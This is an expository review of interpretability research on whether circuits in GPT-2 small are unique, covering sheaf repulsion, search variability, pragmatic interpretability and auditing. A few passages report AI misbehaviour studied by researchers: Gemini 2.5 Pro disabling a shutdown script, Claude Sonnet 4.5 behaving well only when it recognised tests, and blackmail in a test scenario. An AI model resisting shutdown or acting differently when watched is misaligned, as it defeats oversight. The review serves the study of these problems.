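Chen and colleagues consider the work of Méloux and colleagues foundational, but note that it covers simple models and tasks and uses a different notion of circuit from the one researchers apply to transformers. They therefore studied the question in GPT-2 small. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports ties in pretrained models as well, based on exhaustive tests of small neuron groups.

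### Pushing sheaves apart

Chen and colleagues call the assumption they want to test the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. It states that a unique or nearly unique internal mechanism implements each function of a language model, and that this mechanism has a privileged place in the network's structure. They think most circuit researchers take this for granted. Benchmarks with a planted circuit are based on the assumption that there is one right answer, and those that reward small circuits are based on the assumption that further compression leads to a single essential core.

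Their test extends DiscoGP, the mask-learning method described earlier, which looks for sheaves: circuits that must work with everything else set to zero. DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$. A sigmoid function turns it into a value $\sigma(l_e)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the search currently favours keeping the edge. Once the search has found a first sheaf $R$, they run it again with an extra term in the loss:

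$$P_R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $N$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The second search now pays for every edge it reuses, while the rest of DiscoGP's loss stays the same. They call this procedure Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion.

If the task needed the edges in $R$, avoiding them should lower accuracy. On IOI, accuracy did not fall. The procedure produced the two sheaves mentioned earlier, which share only 96 edges (a 4.1% overlap), and both ranked the right name first on every prompt. With either sheaf removed, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

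They repeated this on eight other tasks, including completing Python documentation and choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". The pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91.3% and 100%. Two runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4% across the nine tasks. Adding the penalty therefore revealed much more variety than changing the seed did, and a researcher who had compared only a few seeds might have mistaken 20% for the lowest possible overlap.

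Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to what one would expect by chance. For the IOI pair this isn't quite right. Two random sets of the same sizes, 1,158 and 1,289 edges, from a graph of 32,491 would share about

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The sheaves share about twice as many, and the number would typically vary by only six or seven between random pairs. So the second search kept returning to certain edges even though the loss penalised it for doing so. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers.

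The two sheaves also have a node overlap of 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random node sets of the same size. They therefore differ more in their connections than in their components. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that information flows differently in the two. That is true of the subgraphs, but each component adds a single output to the residual stream, and every edge leaving it carries that output. Two sheaves that select different edges from the same head therefore use the same signal and differ only in which later components receive it.

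### Twenty sheaves

A third search might reconcile a single pair of differing results, so Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches for each task. The 20 IOI sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. When they left out the penalty and changed only the random seed, 20 edges appeared in every sheaf and 6,560 in at least one. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, where 39 of 11,470 edges appeared in every IOI sheaf, though those sheaves averaged only 80% accuracy.

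They conclude that more searches don't converge on a common core. The small fraction of edges common to all twenty sheaves, 11 out of 7,382, is less informative than it looks, because adding a set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly share no edges, and together they would cover about 14,300, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The sheaves therefore come from a limited part of the graph and share a few edges far more consistently than chance would produce.

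The successive searches support the same conclusion. The number of edges common to all the sheaves found so far fell from 918 after the first search to 213 after the second, 41 after the fifth and 11 after the 16th. The last four searches removed none of those 11. This looks like a small core of shared edges, with the rest varying widely between sheaves, and Chen and colleagues found that the core contributed a great deal to the computation.

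### The three-edge sheaf

When they ran intersections of the IOI sheaves alone, with everything else at zero, the subgraphs kept working as they shrank. With only 11 edges left, accuracy was still above 90%. A search through the subsets of these 11 edges then found a sheaf with three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time:

- from the token embeddings to the MLP block in layer 0
- from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
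- from that head to the output

Surprisingly, this short chain can do the task. The head's role may explain why. Wang and colleagues had classified it as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge sheaf, the head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it can't distinguish one position from another and averages over the whole prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers each name's score in proportion to how often it occurs would leave "Mary" ahead. If this is correct, the head works differently in the sheaf than in the intact model, where it attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its score.

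Chen and colleagues next removed these edges from the otherwise complete model:

| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They stress the second row, which shows that no single edge is indispensable. The third row is at least as striking. Without two of its 32,491 edges, the model chose the wrong name more than two times out of three, which is far worse than chance. The three edges form a chain, so cutting any one of them already stops the signal that travels along all three. The collapse after a second cut must therefore involve other routes that use the same edges. The first edge, for example, feeds an MLP block whose output every later component can read.

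Other results made the three edges look essential. Removing them from the sheaves the search found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three, it found no IOI sheaf with accuracy above 80%.

They divided the IOI prompts by the order of the names, ABBA or BABA, and searched each half with the three edges barred. This time they found sparse, highly functional sheaves for both halves, each with less than 3.5% of the edges. They conclude that the core seems indispensable only when researchers treat the two name orders as one task.

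The split also makes the task easier, however. In every ABBA prompt, the right answer is the first name ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"). In every BABA prompt it is the second. A sheaf that has to handle only one order could copy the name from a fixed position without ever detecting which name is repeated, and detecting the repetition is the point of the task. Running each sheaf on prompts with the other order would be a simple check, since a sheaf that relied on position would get nearly all of them wrong. Without such a check, the result shows that the core is unnecessary for two simpler tasks, and it remains possible that every way of doing the full task in GPT-2 small needs part of it. (Whether IOI should count as one task or a family of tasks is a separate matter.)

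### Other search methods

Like DiscoGP, ACDC gives varying results. By default, it takes the heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary because those heads work in parallel. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept the threshold fixed, ACDC returned different circuits. Under interchange ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 in every circuit and 608 in at least one. Under zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, with only 302 in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one. About half of a typical circuit under interchange ablation was the same every time, so ACDC seems to find a stable core there, along with many interchangeable edges.

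The edge attribution patching experiment changed only the names in the prompts, yet the resulting circuits differed, increasingly so as the number of edges grew. This is weaker evidence for equally good alternatives because the circuits performed poorly on IOI, so their differences may be due to error.

The most revealing comparison uses Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues replaced its usual target, the full model's distribution over next tokens, with one that depends only on the answer to the task, and compared runs with different random seeds:

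| Task | Training target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

Matching the full distribution raised the lowest overlap by a factor of three to five. The circuits also became larger, but that explains little of the increase, because random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 1% on IOI and by at most about 5% on the documentation task.

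Chen and colleagues think the agreement under the stricter target comes partly from edges unrelated to IOI. A circuit that has to reproduce the full distribution must keep edges unrelated to choosing between Mary and John, such as those that set the probability of "the" or "her". If every run keeps the same general-purpose edges, the overlap rises even if the runs find different edges for IOI. This concern is reasonable, and the larger circuits are consistent with it.

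But accuracy on a choice between two names is a very weak target, so it isn't surprising that many subgraphs can meet it. It tests one yes-or-no fact per prompt, while the full distribution covers about 50,000 tokens. A circuit that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.2% and "John" 0.1% counts as correct, even though it doesn't reproduce what GPT-2 does. An intermediate target, such as matching the full model's logit difference between the names on every prompt, would help to separate the explanations. It would exclude other tokens, such as "the" and "her", but still require more than the right ranking.

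Even the strict target doesn't yield a unique circuit. With an overlap of 0.34, two thirds of the edges found in either circuit are missing from the other. A lenient metric therefore doesn't explain all the variety, though the 4.1% figure for sheaves depends as much on the leniency of the test as on GPT-2.

### Why different edges can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically for their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a language model contains several faithful circuits for a given task, with little overlap between them. The argument has four steps.

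The first is that the effects of edges add up. Suppose that each edge $e$ makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, whichever other edges are present. One can write its contributions on all the prompts as one long vector $\mathbf{s}_e$. A circuit $C$ then has the logits

$$\mathbf{Z}^C = \mathbf{Z} + \sum_{e \in C} \mathbf{s}_e + \mathbf{R}_C ,$$

where $\mathbf{Z}$ holds the full model's logits and $\mathbf{R}_C$ is a small error. Choosing a circuit becomes a matter of choosing which vectors to add.

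The second step is that there are an enormous number of subgraphs to choose from. A graph with 32,491 edges has more than 10^1900 different subgraphs with 1,000 edges.

Thirdly, many of these sums must nearly coincide. If four edges raise Mary's lead over John by 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, then the first two together have the same effect as the last two, and the pairs share no edge. To show that this has to happen in general, Chen and colleagues divide the space of possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If no contribution is larger than $B$, the sums of $k$ edges over $D$ logit values fit into at most

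$$K = \left( \left\lceil \frac{2kB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1 \right)^{D}$$

cells. When there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must share a cell, and their effects then differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one. So if the circuits outnumber the cells by a large enough factor, some cell must contain two circuits with little overlap.

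Finally, small differences in logits need not change which token is predicted. If the right token leads every other by at least 3 logits and every logit changes by less than 1.5, the right token still comes first. Two circuits with slightly different outputs therefore both match the full model's accuracy exactly if their logits differ from the full model's by less than half the margin.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It omits the normalisation layers in every GPT-2 block and assumes that effects are approximately additive. Additivity is plausible for small changes to a model but much less so for setting about 97% of the edges to zero. It fails in the two-edge network described earlier, with output $\min(1, a+b)$, because the effect of removing one edge depends on whether the other is present.

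The counting condition is hard to meet. If circuits have 1,000 edges and the largest contribution of any edge equals the tolerance $\delta$, a rough calculation shows that the circuits outnumber the cells only when $D$ is less than about 590. That limit covers about 590 prompts if one tracks a single number per prompt, such as Mary's lead over John, but not even one prompt if one tracks the whole distribution over next tokens. The proof counts only one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the limit to about 20. Coincidences can still occur above these limits, but the argument no longer guarantees them. This fits the Edge Pruning results, where the circuits agreed more when they had to match more of the output.

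The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but they needn't agree with the full model. Both might output "John" when the full model doesn't. To rule this out, the proof assumes that pruning changes the logits by less than half the margin. Any circuit that satisfies this assumption is already faithful, so the coincidence isn't needed to explain why it works. A stronger theorem would have to show that many circuits with little overlap have outputs close to the full model's, not just to each other's, and counting cells can't establish that.

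The theorem is therefore best read as showing only that, under its assumptions, a pair of faithful circuits with little overlap exists. It doesn't establish how many such pairs GPT-2 has or imply that a search would find them. Its intuition is still useful because it explains why ties are likely when the graph is large and the test is coarse. The partitions of the ring of cliques multiplied for a related reason, because a huge number of combinations differed only slightly in score.

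### Working alone and working in the model

Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves from backup heads, which they say take over only after damage. They say several circuits for the task are present and active whenever the model runs normally. Their experiments don't establish this, because they test each sheaf with the rest of the model set to zero, which never happens in normal use.

In the XOR network, the pair $h_3, h_4$ computes XOR perfectly on its own. Adding $h_1$ breaks this by turning the output on when both inputs are on, and adding $h_2$ as well repairs it. A subgraph that succeeds alone can therefore fail when more of the network is present, so success in isolation doesn't show what the subgraph contributes to the whole.

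The two IOI sheaves seem to behave like this. Removing the first took away only 96 of the second's 1,289 edges, but the model's accuracy fell to about 46%. If the second were an independent mechanism, active in the normal model, the model would probably have kept much of its ability. The 96 shared edges may include something both sheaves need, which would point to a common core. Or the second sheaf may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case it doesn't describe how GPT-2 does the task. Zeroing so many edges may also have disrupted the components that remained. None of these explanations supports the idea of two self-sufficient circuits running side by side.

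DiscoGP's criteria make it hard to find two fully separate circuits for the same task. A sheaf scores higher when the rest of the model fails at the task. If a model contained two such circuits, removing one would leave the other working, so neither would score well. A sheaf that included parts of both would score better.

The choice of ablation also determines which task the sheaf has to perform. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* says that mean ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit that picks the right name once the context calls for a name. Zero ablation removes that context, so it suits a researcher who wants the circuit for the whole task, including predicting that a name comes next. Chen and colleagues use zero ablation but score only the ranking of the two names. A sheaf can therefore get a perfect score even if it ranks thousands of other words above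 both "Mary" and "John".

Experiments on the intact model would be more direct. A researcher could run GPT-2 on one prompt, replace the signals on the edges unique to the first sheaf with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and then repeat this for the edges unique to the second sheaf, the edges they share, and random edges from the same layers. If both sheaves are active mechanisms, replacing the signals on the edges unique to either should move the output towards the other answer. If only the shared edges have much effect, most of each sheaf is there because the search had to rebuild a working model after setting everything else to zero.

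## The view that circuits need only be useful

Researchers can also set aside the question of which circuit is the real one and judge a circuit by whether it helps them predict what a model will do, change it, or work out why it went wrong. An engineer can repair a machine with a wiring diagram without knowing whether another diagram would have worked as well. Similarly, when network scientists divide a graph only to get manageable pieces, any of several partitions may work.

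The practical argument for judging interpretability by its uses comes largely from teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. They argue that complete explanations are hard to reach and that partial ones already help. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that a behaviour has no unique circuit, so someone who believes in one real circuit could accept it.

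### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. One obstacle is that models pack many features into the same neurons, sometimes across several layers. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair, as when backup heads in the IOI circuit take over from ablated ones, makes ablation results hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single pass through the network is a small part of what needs explaining.

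People who hold this view regard reverse-engineering as one of several approaches worth pursuing. They think networks have some understandable structure that drives the main behaviour, plus many messier rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to leave those rules unexplained.

The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models. It chooses tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. The team adopted this approach after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it had judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a smaller error was good for. Tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on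 autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

The same complaint applies to faithfulness scores. If one circuit keeps 87% of a model's logit difference and another keeps 80%, it isn't obvious what someone could do with the first but not the second.

Understanding can itself be a proxy task if it leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The prompts with an extra "Mary" tested the IOI circuit in this way. Someone could have thought of those prompts without the circuit, which matters more on the pragmatic view than on the others because Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest method that might work.

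Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a circuit. When the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied. The team also holds work on GPT-2 small to a higher standard because that model is so far from current ones. Under the pragmatic view, then, a circuit need not be unique but must be useful, and many published circuits may not meet that standard.

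### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by splitting the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Another is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems.

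Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so in principle two different descriptions could score equally well. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with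 independent methods, a sensible precaution when the training objective may not single out one description.

Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts. Both tools show only what a model represents at a given point, not a circuit, but that may be all an investigator needs.

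Some researchers dislike the new direction. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person argued that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, questions the pessimism and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, complete accounts may be closer than the two teams expect, although a complete account of the neurons could still leave several ways to draw a circuit through them.

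### Explanatory pluralism

The pragmatic view draws philosophical support from explanatory pluralism, the position that understanding often requires several models suited to different purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses it to challenge the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain a heartbeat in terms of chambers and valves, muscle cells, or proteins, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. On this argument, researchers have no reason to expect one privileged level in a neural network either.

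*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a stricter view of explanation. It defines the field as the search for explanations that are falsifiable, refer to real things inside the model, and cover the causal process from end to end. A vector that changes a model's behaviour doesn't explain the behaviour in this sense. Nanda and colleagues would agree, since they class steering as work with model internals and not as interpretability, but they think steering is worth doing anyway.

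Pluralism doesn't make all explanations compatible. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, explanations can coexist when they have different goals or simplify in different ways, for instance by describing different levels. The explanations in that study conflicted because the researchers held both the goal and the kind of simplification fixed.

The four-neuron XOR network described earlier shows the difference. "The network computes XOR" and "$h_1$ detects that at least one input is on, and $h_2$ cancels it when both are" describe the network at different levels, and the second helps explain the first. "The network uses $h_1$ and $h_2$" and "the network uses $h_3$ and $h_4$" are both about neurons and answer the same question. Both are true if each means only that the pair can compute XOR alone. If each means that the network depends on that pair and no other, they contradict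 each other, and both are false because the network still computes XOR after losing either one of the pairs.

### When one handle is enough

Someone who only wants to change a behaviour can often ignore the alternatives. In the XOR network, fixing $h_2$ at 2 keeps the sum at or below zero, which turns the output off for every input. This works even if the person doesn't know that $h_3$ and $h_4$ exist.

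Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team made a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector to make the model less aware of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nobody could fully explain how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

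How much of the mechanism researchers need to know depends on what they want to conclude. One successful intervention is enough to show that the 0% was misleading, as long as the vector didn't cause the misbehaviour itself. Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did, but say that researchers should check. To show that the model would misbehave at most 8% of the time when it believed the situation was real, researchers would also have to rule out that it could still recognise a test in other ways despite the vector. The vector only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher.

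Two interventions can also look equivalent but have different effects. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but unlike another intervention, they didn't lead it to commit blackmail in a test scenario. Anyone who had tried only one of these interventions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, so even practical work sometimes has to compare alternatives.

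### Showing that a behaviour is gone

Removing a behaviour is harder than steering it. Suppose someone wants the XOR network to lose the ability to compute XOR, and deletes neurons by setting them to zero:

| Neurons deleted | What the rest computes | Pair that could still compute XOR alone |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | XOR | $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
| $h_3$ and $h_4$ | XOR | $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| $h_2$ | "at least one input is on" | $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
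| $h_1$ and $h_3$ | "only $b$ is on" | none |

A researcher who found and deleted either pair would have removed a real, sufficient circuit without changing the network's behaviour. Deleting $h_2$ alone is more misleading. The network then fails on one of its four inputs, so a test would suggest that XOR is gone, but deleting $h_1$ as well restores it.

Steering requires only that some intervention works. For removal in this strong sense, if $N$ is the set of all components and $R$ the set removed, the claim is

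$$\text{for every } C \subseteq N \setminus R, \quad C \text{ does not produce the behaviour.}$$

This claim requires a complete list of circuits, or an argument that covers any not on the list. It doesn't strictly require a unique circuit, since someone who knew all six of the XOR network's perfect circuits could break every one of them. If the circuit were unique, the requirement would be easy to meet because the list would have one entry.

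Nobody can check every subgraph of GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues came closest to a removal test by searching for circuits that work without the three core edges. Searching for alternatives to those edges is the right kind of test, but a failed search can't prove that no circuit remains.

The strong claim is unnecessary if the concern is only how the model behaves in ordinary use, because one can test the altered model on enough varied prompts and ignore its circuits. It is needed when a later change to the model might bring the behaviour back, or when the tests might miss the situations that trigger it. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for robust guarantees. People who hold the pragmatic view can accept this limit, but then they can't rely on a useful circuit as evidence that a dangerous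 ability is absent.

Monitoring raises the same issue. One reliable signal of deception is enough to catch a model deceiving people. But to treat the absence of that signal as evidence of honesty, one would have to know that the model couldn't deceive people in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

### Explanations that a second analyst can check

Companies and regulators may also want explanations that outsiders can verify. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to verify them. They point to a dispute about how neural networks learn group operations, mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory, peer-reviewed explanations. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each was partly right, but that differences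 in method had made them impossible to compare. An outsider could not have known this from reading either paper.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that practical success is enough by arguing that if a researcher says a model "steers well", someone still has to define what that means and check that the benchmark resembles real use. This is a fair point, and the pragmatic view already includes it. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on explicit admissions of lying but miss strategic deception, and they advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of an explanation needs testing when the application works.

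The proposed audits would check the explanation itself by testing whether a result holds with several kinds of corrupted prompt, whether the method also finds structure in random models, and whether interventions support the causal claims. Auditors would also trace each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it, so that a claim loses support when one of its assumptions fails. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop the detailed rules on a shared platform that also collects replications and negative results. They haven't tested the platform, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

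One of their examples shows what such a check can miss. Let $F_D(M, C)$ measure the difference in behaviour between the model $M$ and the circuit $C$ on a dataset $D$. A circuit is minimal if removing any component makes the difference larger:

$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C .$$

In the XOR network, the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ passes this test, and so does the pair $h_3$ and $h_4$. An auditor could correctly certify either pair as a minimal circuit. The certificate would be wrong only if the company claimed that its pair was *the* minimal circuit, or that the other neurons didn't matter.

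A second analyst can check an explanation in two ways. The weaker check is to repeat the tests on the circuit a company filed, which requires good records but does not require the circuit to be unique. The stronger check is to start from the model and see whether a new search leads to a compatible explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, adopts the stronger standard for technical documents filed under the EU's AI Act, and finds that 73.2% of pairs of defensible analyses lead to different statements about the same model.

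The strong standard seems right when someone's rights depend on the explanation. The Act entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to an explanation of the decision's main elements. If one sound analysis traces a refused loan to the applicant's income and another traces it to their address, the applicant doesn't know what to contest, even if both analyses identified circuits that work.

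A company could also file a more modest claim. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates, test them against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain they are. The company might present two circuits that work equally well, state where they agree, and name the alternatives that the tests ruled out. A second analyst could then check the claim without finding the same circuit. The filing would also help the loan applicant. If both circuits depended on income and only one on address, the applicant could see that income was the secure part of the explanation.

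## Whether circuits survive a change of threshold, ablation or metric

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-evaluated circuits that other researchers had published, changing only the test. The faithfulness scores changed so much that the three researchers think Wang and colleagues might have found a different IOI circuit if they had used another test. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

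### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at every token position where the IOI circuit doesn't use them. Each of these changes to the test shifts the score:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
| Ablate without regard to token position | Lower |
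| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, where it favours the wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions fits their claim best. That method gave a median score well above 100%.

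The last row of the table involves no change to the model. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The number of prompts used to compute the mean also matters. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names.

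Scores on single prompts varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace most of these extremes to dividing by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100%, although the gap is only 0.2. In their experiments, the worst scores mostly came from prompts where the full model had little preference, and the raw gap on those prompts tended to be small. The outliers are therefore probably harmless, but the division doesn't explain why the median moves when the ablation changes.

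The ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this on a Tracr model whose program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The only information the program needs from one edge is each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that relied on swaps between prompts, but they compared the results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, which none of the methods fully recovered. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the correct circuit for swaps instead, and adapted two of the methods to edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

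The two reference circuits don't contradict each other. One contains what the model needs when its positions are given, and the other also contains the source of the positions. Some of the variation between published circuits may likewise come from researchers asking different questions. But this defence works only if someone can say what question a researcher is asking by choosing a given setting, and it is hard to see how taking a mean over four prompts instead of a hundred changes the question.

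In the same year, Hanna and colleagues advised researchers to compare circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap. The advice is sound, but it needs a test of faithfulness that people agree on.

### Repeating the search on new data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for circuits. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of its uncertainty.

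They first measured the effect of patching one edge on one prompt. In GPT-2 small, they computed this effect exactly, rather than estimating it from gradients, and found that its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was often close to 0.5. When they estimated the effect with edge attribution patching, the coefficient often exceeded 1, so the gradient approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

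Edges near the cut-off can enter or leave a circuit from one sample of prompts to the next, even when researchers know their average effects quite precisely. If an edge's effect has a mean of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.050 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.005. But if a second edge has a mean of 0.098 and the same spread, and only one of the two can stay in the circuit, the sample will rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

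Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on resampled data in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

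| How the data changed | Average edge overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (resampling the same prompts with replacement) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.799 | 0.150 |

On IOI, Llama's circuits had an error of 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment, which reused old prompts, and 0.15 with new datasets. It is odd that reusing prompts changed the circuits more, so the experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the amount of data. The highest score, GPT-2 small's overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, is less impressive than it looks because most of the settings tried on that task gave a circuit with a single edge.

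Changing the settings had larger effects. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG summed the scores across prompts and used mean ablation, while another took the median score and used corrupted values. Their circuits had nearly equal errors (0.19 and 0.20) but an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three. Even if the smaller circuit had been nested in the larger one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. Most of the change seems to come from the median, because the overlap was 0.571 when Méloux and colleagues kept the sum and changed only the ablation. That is the overlap expected if all 16 edges of the new circuit were among the original 28.

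The errors may also be nearly equal because the circuits are so small that they barely affect the output, in which case the test can't distinguish them. All five methods that used corrupted values had the same error and KL divergence to two digits, though their circuits ranged from 10 to 23 edges. On IOI, five circuits of 3 to 12 edges again had identical scores, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Scoring an empty circuit would be an easy way to check this explanation.

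The circuits differed, but only within a small part of the graph. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the instability could disappear with more prompts or better estimates. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

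### A grid of defensible analyses

In the study of filings under the EU's AI Act, Mahale varied the settings much more widely. Mahale pre-registered the study, which means publishing the plan and the decision rules before running the main experiment, and took every setting from a published implementation. On GPT-2 small and IOI, the grid combined:

- seven search objectives
- seven ablations, five of which also needed one of four kinds of corrupted prompt
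- four evaluation metrics
- three thresholds
- two versions of the prompts
- five random seeds, which chose the sample of prompts

This makes 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so the remaining 7,561 produced a statement.

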